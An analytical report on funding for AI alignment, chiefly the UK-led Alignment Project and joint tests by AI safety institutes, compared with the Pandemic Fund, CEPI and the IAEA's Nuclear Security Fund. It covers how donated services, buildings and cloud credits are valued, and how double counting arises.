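The IAEA prepares its accounts under standards written by the International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB). IPSASB's current rules on income, *IPSAS 47* (2024), apply to accounting periods that begin in 2026 or later. They treat donated goods and donated services very differently.

An organisation has to record donated goods once it controls them and can measure their value reliably. It records supplies at fair value, roughly the market price on the day they arrive. It records equipment and buildings kept for its own use at "current operational value", roughly what it would pay for the use it can still get from them.

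An organisation may choose whether to record donated services, but IPSASB strongly encourages it to describe those it receives, particularly if its work depends on them. The board made recording optional because the recipient often has too little control over the people who help, and because it's often hard to say what their help is worth. Many volunteers have little training, and their work differs from what the organisation would otherwise buy.

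The board's examples of such services range from volunteer firefighters to technical assistance from other governments. The second reason is weaker for AI safety because, under the rules, an organisation may be able to value professional services that are readily available on the market. The work of an engineer on loan from another government is much easier to value than that of a parent who helps in a classroom.

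Recording a donated service usually leaves an organisation's surplus unchanged, because the organisation uses the service at once and so adds the same value to both its income and its expenses. But recording it makes the organisation look larger. If two agencies each spend €10 million in cash and each receive €5 million worth of expert time, one may report expenses of €15 million and the other €10 million, and both will have followed the rules.

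An announced gift doesn't count as an asset until the recipient has an enforceable claim to it. In the IPSASB's example, a school burns down and the government announces that it will pay for rebuilding. The school records nothing at that point. The same would apply to a government's offer of staff or a company's offer of computing.

### What the IAEA records and leaves out

The IAEA recorded these gifts in kind in 2024:

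| Gift | € million |
|---|---|
| Buildings of the Vienna headquarters | 6.07 |
| Land under the Vienna headquarters | 1.43 |
| Buildings and land elsewhere, including laboratories in Monaco and Seibersdorf | 2.03 |
| Equipment and supplies | 0.68 |
| Total | 10.21 |

Premises account for 93% of the total, and the Austrian government provides the largest part. The IAEA values the headquarters buildings at its share of their yearly depreciation (their cost spread over their expected life), including improvements that Austria has paid for, and adds a notional rent for the land. The buildings are therefore valued at roughly what they cost the donor, rather than at the rent that similar offices would fetch.

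Under this method, the recorded value of the buildings fell by 3% between 2023 and 2024, although the IAEA's share of the complex stayed at 53.8%. This is probably because some parts became fully depreciated. Those parts add nothing to the total, even if people still work in them.

The whole headquarters gift is recorded at €7.5 million a year, or about €2,800 per employee. A commercial landlord would probably charge more. At 25 square metres per person and €15 per square metre a month, both figures invented for illustration, the annual rent would be €4,500 per employee, or about €12 million in all.

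The IAEA values donated equipment at the price of the same or similar goods on an active market, and it records only items worth €3,000 or more. If it applies that threshold to each item separately, it would record nothing for a gift of 100 radiation detectors worth €2,500 each. It values goods that it passes on to member countries at their cost or replacement cost, whichever is lower.

The IAEA records no donated services, although it reports receiving a significant amount. They include training, consultancy, laboratory analysis and help with running technical meetings. Donors also cover the travel of invited speakers and trainers, and provide "cost-free experts", who work for the agency without being on its payroll. Some nuclear security training takes place at national support centres, so the host country presumably provides the rooms and some of the teachers. The IAEA leaves services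 out for the same reason the IPSASB gives, which is uncertainty about control and value.

The omission could be large, since about 70 cost-free experts, valued at the agency's average staff cost, would be worth as much as everything in the table. Expert time is also the main contribution governments make to the AI network. The IAEA's official €10.2 million covers office buildings, so it is not comparable with an estimate of the network's staff time.

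### Amazon's £5 million of cloud credits

The computing credits that the UK government announced with the Alignment Project let researchers use Amazon's data centres for free. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funding package may combine cash, computing credits and expert researchers' time, and the funders decide the mix case by case.

The £5 million is a maximum, so it gives little indication of how much computing researchers received. It may not cover all the donated computing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report, names Anthropic as a second source of computing, and the project also offers credits for using AI models through their developers' paid interfaces.

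The table below values Amazon's offer in several ways. Only the £5 million figure is published. The assumptions are that large customers get 30% off the list price, that providing the computing costs Amazon 60% of the list price, and that researchers use half of the credits.

| Basis | Calculation | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the whole offer | Published ceiling | 5.0 |
| Price a large customer would pay | 70% of £5 million | 3.5 |
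| Amazon's cost for the whole offer | 60% of £5 million | 3.0 |
| List price of the share used | 50% of £5 million | 2.5 |
| Amazon's cost for the share used | 60% of £2.5 million | 1.5 |

The 60% includes a share of the cost of chips, buildings and staff. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, Amazon's extra cost would be mostly electricity. At 10% of the list price, the £2.5 million of credits that researchers used would have cost the company £0.25 million, a twentieth of the headline figure. If the machines were fully booked, each donated hour would cost Amazon what a customer would have paid for it, and the credits used would have cost about £1.75 million.

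How much of the credit a team uses depends on its research. Split equally among the 60 projects, the full offer comes to £83,000 each. A team that trains and tests models could use that up quickly, but some funded researchers, in fields such as cognitive science and learning theory, need little more than a laptop. Most projects also have two years or less to use the credits.

Estimating what the researchers would otherwise have paid is harder. If they would have spent £1 million of their grants on computing, the credits freed £1 million for salaries and other costs. The rest of the computing let them run more experiments but did not replace any spending.

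Amazon's cost for the share used, £1.5 million under these assumptions, is the fairest measure of what the company gave. Amazon is probably the only party that knows its costs, which may be why the announcement uses a round number at list price. The credits come from a company, so the choice of method doesn't affect the estimates of what governments have put into the project. But if the £27 million includes the credits, valuing them at £1.5 million would lower the wide count of AI safety money by about $4.7 million.

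The accounting rules wouldn't settle how to value donated computing. Under the IPSASB's standards, a recipient could leave it out of its accounts because it looks more like a service than like goods, which the standards define as tangible. If the institute only arranges for Amazon to supply the researchers, it would be an agent under the same standards and wouldn't count the computing as its own income. British government departments follow different standards, so these are only a guide to how the institute might treat the credits.

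### The staff cost of a joint test

In July 2025 members of the network met in Vancouver alongside ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), they published the findings of their third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Four Australian organisations did technical work for the exercise.

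The department's account lists the organisations but not the number of people or the hours they worked, so a cost estimate needs assumptions. Nine members sent representatives to Vancouver, so nine is the upper limit here for how many took part in the tests. The other inputs in the table are guesses.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | 6 | 9 |
| People per member | 3 | 8 |
| Weeks of full-time work per person | 4 | 10 |
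| Person-weeks in total | 72 | 720 |
| Cost per person-week | €3,350 | €6,700 |
| Staff cost of the exercise | €0.24 million | €4.8 million |

The lower weekly cost is the IAEA's average staff cost divided by 44 working weeks. The higher cost is double that, because AI specialists are expensive and some of the work may go to contractors. Eight people per member is not excessive, since it would mean two from each of the four Australian organisations.

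The high estimate is 20 times the low one. The assumed number of person-weeks varies by a factor of ten and the assumed pay by a factor of two, so a published total of hours worked would remove most of the uncertainty. Neither estimate includes computing, travel or access to the models.

In dollars, the range for one exercise is about $0.3 million to $5.6 million. The narrow count of government money in the Alignment Project starts at $7 million, so one exercise at the top of the range would come close to that. The network completed three exercises within about eight months of its founding, although the first involved only three institutes and one model and probably cost less.

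These results are the full staff cost. The extra cost of working together may be much lower, because the institutes might have run similar tests on their own. In that case the exercise added only the time they spent agreeing on methods and comparing results, and sharing the work may have saved money.

Valuing the exercise by what each member would otherwise have paid gives absurdly large totals. In the high case, each of the nine members spends about €0.5 million and gets results that would have cost it €4.8 million to produce alone. Each could fairly report a saving of €4.3 million, but together these savings come to €38 million, eight times what all nine spent.

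### Counting the same staff twice

A member could report its institute's whole budget as national spending and then report the testers' time as an international contribution. Anyone who added the two figures would count the same salaries twice.

Canada's institute has an average budget of C$10 million a year. In the high case, an equal share of the joint test would be about C$0.8 million. Canada could correctly report spending of C$10 million, including C$0.8 million of international work. Adding the C$0.8 million to the C$10 million would count it twice and overstate the total as C$10.8 million.

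For Britain, whose institute planned to spend £66 million in 2025/26, the same share would be under 1% of the budget. An error that size hardly matters in a national total but matters much more in a total for joint work, where a few million dollars can change the result noticeably.

The IAEA avoids double counting at a research centre it runs with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's food agency. About 150 people work there, and each organisation records only the staff it employs. In 2024 the IAEA put €13.0 million of its members' dues into the centre and the FAO put in $5.0 million, a total of about €17.6 million. If both had reported the whole centre as their own, the total would have been €35 million. The IAEA also deducts charges between its own funds before it reports its total income. In 2024 these charges were coincidentally also €17.6 million.

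The AI institutes belong to different governments, and no common set of accounts removes double counting between them. In the Alignment Project, for example, the UK AISI offers grant holders regular support from its own alignment researchers. If each of the 60 projects took half a day of a researcher's time a week, the support would amount to six full-time jobs, costing about £1 million over 15 months at the IAEA's average staff cost. That is a real contribution to the project, but the institute's budget presumably pays for it already, so adding it to that budget would count it twice.

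Australia's contribution to the joint test raises a similar question. One of the four organisations was Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, which also handles Australia's A$2.2 million a year for research on AI-generated content. If some of that money paid the Data61 testers, adding their time to the middle count of AI safety money would count it twice. The other organisations include a university institute and a private security firm. Their time is an Australian government contribution only if the government paid for it.

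Experts on loan can also be counted twice. A government may give an agency cash to pay for an expert's post and also list the expert in its own records as a gift in kind. The agency's accounts would show only the cash, but a list of donors' contributions would show both.

The safest way to avoid these errors is to report staff time in a separate column, with the employer's name and the number of person-weeks, and never to add it to a budget that already includes the same people's pay.

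## The funds and the AI safety money side by side

The table below compares the three funds with the three counts of AI safety money, in millions of US dollars. Euros are converted at $1.17, the World Bank's rate for 30 June 2025, and pounds at $1.34, the rate in September 2026. An asterisk marks an estimate, and "not stated" means the published accounts don't give the figure.

| | Total pledged since founding | Cash received in a year | Cash paid out in a year | Money free of earmarks in a year |
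|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund | 2,672 | 448 | 174 | 448 |
| CEPI | 4,328 | not stated | 140–300* | not stated |
| Nuclear Security Fund | not stated (at least 233*) | 38* | 39 | 4.6 |
| AI safety, narrow count | 7–28* | not stated | 3–28* | not stated |
| AI safety, middle count | 11–42* | not stated | 7–32* | not stated |
| AI safety, wide count | 44–53 | not stated | 22–44* | not stated |

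The narrow count includes only government money in the Alignment Project. The middle count adds the Canadian grants and the Australian and Korean money for research on AI-generated content. The wide count also includes money from companies and charities.

The yearly figures cover different periods. The Pandemic Fund's figures are for the year to June 2025, and the Nuclear Security Fund's are for 2024. CEPI's figure is the range estimated earlier for its core programme, averaged over 2022–2026. The AI figures are for the first twelve months of the Alignment Project's grants, which probably began around March 2026.

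CEPI's funding overview lists contributions by five-year programme, so it shows neither yearly receipts nor how much money came without conditions. The IAEA counts the Nuclear Security Fund's donors since 2002 but doesn't give a total for their contributions. The fund spent €132 million from 2020 to 2024 and held €67 million at the end of that period, so donors must have given it at least about €199 million ($233 million), less any interest. The true total is probably much higher, because the fund was already 18 years old in 2020. According to the EEAS, the EU alone has given nearly €67 million to the IAEA's nuclear security work since 2003. That is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project.

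No public account shows when money reached or left the AI projects, so the estimates of what they paid out assume that the Alignment Project's grants all started together and cost the same each month. The low estimate assumes that every grant lasts two years, and the high estimate a year or less. The middle and wide counts add one year of Australian and Korean money, and the wide count also adds $4.25 million from charities, spread over one to four years.

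### From 74 times to 6 times

The Alignment Project's headline total is £27 million, or $36.2 million. The Pandemic Fund's is $2,672 million, 74 times as much, and CEPI's is $4,328 million, just under 120 times as much. The Pandemic Fund ratio would rise to about 80 using the pledges of nearly $3 billion in the fund's factsheet, and to 318 using its $11.5 billion portfolio, most of which is money from other sources.

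These ratios compare promises made over very different lengths of time. CEPI's total covers more than nine years and includes the emergency money for COVID-19. The Pandemic Fund's total includes the unsigned American pledge and instalments that donors will pay over several years.

The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which helps keep nuclear material from terrorists, spent €33 million ($39 million) in 2024, only 7% more than the Alignment Project's £27 million ($36 million). These figures make joint government spending on AI alignment look closer to spending on nuclear security than it is. The IAEA spent its €33 million in one year and will probably spend a similar amount in the next, while the Alignment Project's money has to last for the whole life of its grants, and at least a fifth of it came from a company.

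To compare like with like, the £27 million needs to be turned into a yearly amount, which depends on how long the grants run. The project recommends 6 to 24 months for most of them. The next table shows how many times larger each fund's yearly payments are than the Alignment Project's for three average lengths:

| Average grant length | Alignment Project, first year, $ million | Nuclear Security Fund | Pandemic Fund | CEPI |
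|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months or less | 36 | 1.1 times | 4.8 times | 4 to 8 times |
| 15 months | 29 | 1.3 times | 6.0 times | 5 to 10 times |
| 24 months | 18 | 2.1 times | 9.6 times | 8 to 17 times |

At 15 months, the middle of the recommended range, the Pandemic Fund is six times as large as the Alignment Project instead of 74 times. Most of the drop is because the Pandemic Fund had paid out only a small part of what donors had promised. If it pays out faster as its projects mature, the ratio will rise again even without new donations.

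The last row may be closer to the truth than the middle one, because longer grants are probably larger. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance says that funders consider a project's duration when deciding how much to give it. If there were only two grants, one of £200,000 for 6 months and one of £800,000 for 24 months, their average length would be 15 months, but the funders would pay out 60% of the money in the first year, compared with 80% if both grants lasted 15 months.

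Even this treats the Alignment Project as if it were a standing programme. The average yearly spending of a fund that keeps making grants is the size of each round divided by the years between rounds, however long the grants last. If a second round of £27 million followed two years after the first, the average would be £13.5 million a year. If there is never a second round, the yearly figure falls to zero once the current grants end. From 2020 to 2024, the Nuclear Security Fund spent $155 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project will spend over any five years unless it raises more money.

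Leaving out private money widens the gap. Governments put between £5 million and £21 million into the project, which is $5 million to $23 million in the first year of the 15-month grants. The Nuclear Security Fund's expenditure is 1.7 to 7 times that amount, and the Pandemic Fund's payments are 8 to 32 times. Excluding foundations from the Pandemic Fund's total would hardly change this, since they supplied about 2% of its cash.

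The Pandemic Fund also pays in advance, while the Alignment Project mostly pays in arrears. If the Pandemic Fund's agencies had spent only half of the $174 million by the end of the year, the ratio at 15 months would be three instead of six. Nobody publishes how much the agencies had spent, so the table covers only payments.

Counting only money without earmarks changes the order again. The trustee lists the Pandemic Fund's entire balance as money "with no restrictions", so all of the year's $448 million counts. That is almost a hundred times the $4.6 million the IAEA received for nuclear security that was not tied to specific activities, although the Pandemic Fund paid out only four and a half times as much as the Nuclear Security Fund spent. OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) for the Alignment Project went through the shared selection process and would come to $6 million a year over 15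 months. One company therefore gave the AI project about as much flexible money per year as all donors combined gave the IAEA's fund. It isn't known how much of the governments' AI money is equally flexible, because each funder can choose which projects it pays for.

### The same three donors

The gap is partly due to who contributes. The United States and the European Commission account for 60% of the money pledged to the Pandemic Fund, and neither backs the Alignment Project. Britain, Canada and Australia contribute to both, so their contributions allow a fairer comparison of how much governments give once they join.

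According to the World Bank's accounts, the UK, Canada and Australia have signed agreements to give the Pandemic Fund £25 million, C$50 million and A$90 million respectively. These total about $129 million, part of which is still unpaid. That is between 4.5 and 19 times the $7 million to $29 million of government money in the Alignment Project.

Canada has given the Pandemic Fund about fifty times what it gave the Alignment Project, assuming that the grants to Canadian researchers were in Canadian dollars. Britain supplied most of the governments' share of the AI money, so if that share is near the top of its range, Britain has given about the same amount to each. Australia's contribution to the Alignment Project is not stated. The 74 to 1 ratio of the headline totals reflects the absence of the United States and the European Union from the AI funding more than it reflects Britain's priorities.

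### Different work and smaller dangers

The three funds and the Alignment Project pay for different things, and the same sum buys much more in some areas than in others. Projects from the Pandemic Fund's first two rounds trained over 140,000 health workers and improved over 12,000 facilities, according to the fund's board. The Alignment Project's £27 million ($36 million) would come to about $280,000 per country if spread over the 128 countries in the fund's portfolio. If an alignment researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 270 years of work, which could be a large addition to a small field.

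This is a good reason not to read the ratio as a measure of how well protected the world is from each danger, but it still measures how much governments will put into a joint effort. CEPI is the closest match because it also pays for research, and it is still 5 to 10 times as large at 15 months. Some of that difference is due to the cost of vaccine trials, which need factories, clinics and thousands of volunteers.

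The applications suggest that £27 million does not cover all the alignment research worth doing. UK AISI funded 60 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. At the average grant of £450,000, all 101 would have cost about £45 million. Reviewers may have rejected the other 41 on their merits, but OpenAI's money was meant for projects that had already passed review, so at least some good proposals had been waiting for funding.

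A second difference is that much of the funds' work concerns events far short of a global catastrophe. The Pandemic Fund quickly sent $129 million to countries affected by mpox. Its projects tracked 31 outbreaks against the "7-1-7" target of detecting an outbreak within seven days, reporting it within one and completing the first response within another seven. Most such outbreaks stay local. The IAEA has helped protect 78 major public events, such as large sports competitions, over 20 years. Radioactive material released at one of these events could kill people and close a city centre for a long time, but it would not threaten a whole country.

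One way to allow for this is to ask what share of each fund's work would have to concern catastrophes for the fund to match the Alignment Project. With 15-month grants the shares are:

- about a sixth of the Pandemic Fund's yearly payments;
- about three-quarters of the Nuclear Security Fund's expenditure;
- between a tenth and a fifth of CEPI's core spending.

Someone who thinks that only 5% of the Pandemic Fund's work bears on catastrophes should therefore conclude that states already pay more for AI alignment, even if the headline ratio is 74. But the same test has to apply to the AI money, so that conclusion holds only if all of the Alignment Project's work bears on catastrophes. The Australian and Korean money in the middle count is for research on fraud, impersonation and sexual images, which are serious harms but not catastrophes.

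The discount is also hard to apply to pandemics because the same laboratories detect local and global outbreaks, and nobody can tell in the first week which kind a cluster of cases will become. The Pandemic Fund deliberately pays for systems that can detect any infectious disease, so much of its spending on local outbreaks also prepares for large ones. Similarly, trained guards at a nuclear site protect against the theft of both small radioactive sources and weapons-usable material. A five-sixths discount looks too steep to me for the Pandemic Fund, but a one-quarter discount for nuclear security doesn't.

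### Age and national budgets

The Alignment Project launched only in July 2025, and the Nuclear Security Fund was also small at first. By 31 July 2003, no more than nineteen months after the fund began, donors had pledged $22.9 million and paid $13.3 million, according to the IAEA (2003). American consumer prices have risen by about 80% since then, so the pledges would be worth around $41 million today. The two had similar headline totals at a similar age.

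They had different backers, though. Twenty-one governments had pledged to the nuclear fund by then, including Iran with $30,000, and the United States accounted for two-thirds of the money. The only private donor listed, an American non-profit called the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had pledged 5%. The governments' pledges come to about $39 million in today's money, 1.4 to 5.6 times what governments have put into the Alignment Project.

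The Alignment Project's newness explains even less of its gap with the Pandemic Fund, which had received $1,121 million by June 2023, nine months after the World Bank set it up. COVID-19 had just killed millions of people, and the G20 had asked for the fund. No comparable disaster preceded the Alignment Project. Both older funds also started inside large organisations that already had member states, accountants and ways of collecting money, whereas Britain had to assemble the AI project's backers one by one. Whether donors give again matters more for the future. The nuclear fund's donors have kept giving for more than two decades, while the Alignment Project has yet to hold a second funding round.

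All of these figures leave out what governments spend at home. Including it would greatly increase the AI total, since the British institute's planned budget for 2025/26, £66 million, is about three times what the Alignment Project pays out in a year on the 15-month assumption. The pandemic total would also grow, probably by more. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), which tracks progress towards having tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, describes that work as heavily dependent on a few funders. Funding for this research fell again in the 2024 financial year, and in 2025 the United States closed two of its large programmes, one for vaccines and one for antiviral drugs. Without totals for national spending on both sides, nobody can tell whether including it would raise or lower the ratio.

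A comparison of joint spending can reasonably leave out national budgets, but doing so raises the harder question of whether joint spending is the right tool for AI. An outbreak can begin in any country, including one that can't afford a laboratory, so richer countries protect themselves by paying for laboratories abroad, and a joint fund is a natural way to do that. But companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI systems, and those countries can pay for their own research. On this view, it is sensible to keep the shared fund small and leave the rest to national budgets.

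The argument for pooling is that published alignment research benefits everyone, so each government has a reason to wait for others to pay. Pooling money is the usual remedy. A joint fund could also give countries without a leading AI company some say over how companies elsewhere test their systems, which they mostly lack now. Which view is right depends largely on whether national programmes leave important work undone. The joint money added little if Britain would have funded the same 60 projects alone, but it brought in new money if the smaller countries would otherwise have funded nothing.

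### What would be enough

Spending on other dangers can't show how much money AI safety needs, because all four efforts might have too little or too much. The gap between the Pandemic Fund and the Alignment Project could also narrow without helping AI researchers. If the Pandemic Fund halved its payments, it would be three times as large as the Alignment Project instead of six times. Research budgets for pandemic preparedness are already falling, so this could happen.

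The alternative is to estimate what the work would cost. For pandemics, the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report by experts whom the G20 countries asked to look at the financing of preparedness, sets three minimum benchmarks:

- at least $15 billion a year in international money for regional and global public goods, meaning things that protect many countries at once, such as shared surveillance;
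- at least 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP a year in every country for preparedness and response;
- at least 0.5% to 1% of security and defence budgets in G20 and other richer countries for biosecurity, surveillance and the 100-day goal.

For a country with a GDP of $1 trillion that spends 2% of it on defence, the second benchmark comes to $1 billion to $2 billion a year and the third to $100 million to $200 million. For the world economy, roughly $115 trillion, the GDP benchmark would come to $115 billion to $230 billion a year. The $15 billion of international money is a small part of that, so the panel evidently expects most of the money for preparedness to come from countries' own budgets.

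The two funds' share of the $15 billion also depends on whether money is counted when they receive it or when they pay it out. The Pandemic Fund received $448 million in a year, and CEPI's core contributions averaged about $340 million, which together make 5%. The two paid out $314 million to $474 million, or 2% to 3%. Development banks and bilateral aid also pay for work across borders, so neither result means that the other 95% or more is missing. How much they pay is uncertain, which makes the benchmarks hard to check. To fill this gap, the G20 High Level Independent Panel wants a yearly tracker of pandemic spending by countries, development banks and companies, similar to those that the OECD keeps for aid and NATO for defence.

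A list of needs can also show gaps that a total hides. In June 2026, during the Ebola epidemic, the panel's co-chairs called for urgent financing. The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* reports progress in paying for the development of vaccines and treatments. But there was still no standing arrangement to pay for buying, storing and delivering them for the various Ebola viruses. Doubling CEPI's budget would improve every ratio in the first table but might leave that gap unchanged.

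A benchmark depends on judgements about how much protection is enough, what work that requires, what the work would cost and how much of it governments already fund. Changing any of these judgements changes the estimate, and the people who make the estimates often work in the field that would receive the money. Others do check the estimates, as Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) did in *Closing the Deal?*, which examined the panel's report for a University of Leeds group that re-evaluates the case for pandemic preparedness.

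CEPI's $3.6 billion price for its next programme is a narrower kind of needs estimate because it covers one strategy, and anyone can ask whether each part is worth its cost. The IAEA's list of nuclear security projects without a donor is narrower still.

AI safety has no comparable needs-based estimate, and one would be hard to produce because researchers don't agree on what would count as having solved alignment, or on which lines of research would lead there. CEPI, by contrast, can aim for a vaccine within 100 days and work out how many trials and factories that requires. A government could copy the panel's method and set aside, say, 1% of its public spending on AI for safety, but no costing would support that percentage. Some parts of AI safety would be easier to price. For example, the network of AI safety institutes could estimate the staff and computing needed to test every major new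 model within a month of its release, though that estimate wouldn't cover alignment research as a whole.

The 800 applications to the Alignment Project measure only how many people wanted a grant, and the number would have changed if the call had been longer or the grants larger. The same is true of the heavy demand for Pandemic Fund grants.

### Earlier comparisons of this kind

The best-known comparison of spending to reduce catastrophic risk is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

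Both amounts are for one year, but they are measured at slightly different stages. The treaty's budget is what member states have agreed to pay, and they often pay late, while a restaurant's accounts record money actually taken in or spent. The gap between the two amounts is too wide for this to affect the result.

The larger weakness is that the $1.4 million paid for meetings and a handful of staff, and the convention has no inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does inspect chemical plants, had a budget of about €70 million a year at the time, more than fifty times as much. This comparison is more informative than the one with a restaurant because it shows what a treaty with inspections costs, though it still leaves out the far larger sums that governments spend at home on defence against biological weapons. Ord also wrote that humanity spends more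 on ice cream each year than on ensuring that its own technologies don't destroy it. The restaurant and ice cream comparisons convey how little attention a danger gets, but neither was an estimate of how much to spend.

Funds' own comparisons can mix periods more seriously. The Pandemic Fund (2026) puts its operating costs at 0.45% of cumulative contributions. But the trustee had paid out $26.24 million for administration by June 2025, which is 1.5% of the cash that contributors had paid in. The lower percentage seems to come from dividing one year's costs by total contributions since founding. The trustee paid $11.38 million for administration in the year to June 2025, which is 0.43% of all pledges and signed contributions. If the fund did calculate it this way, the percentage will keep falling as donors give more, even if running costs stay the same.

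With 15-month grants, the Alignment Project pays out $29 million in its first year. That is about twenty times the budget Ord reported for the Biological Weapons Convention, but a sixth of the Pandemic Fund's payments.
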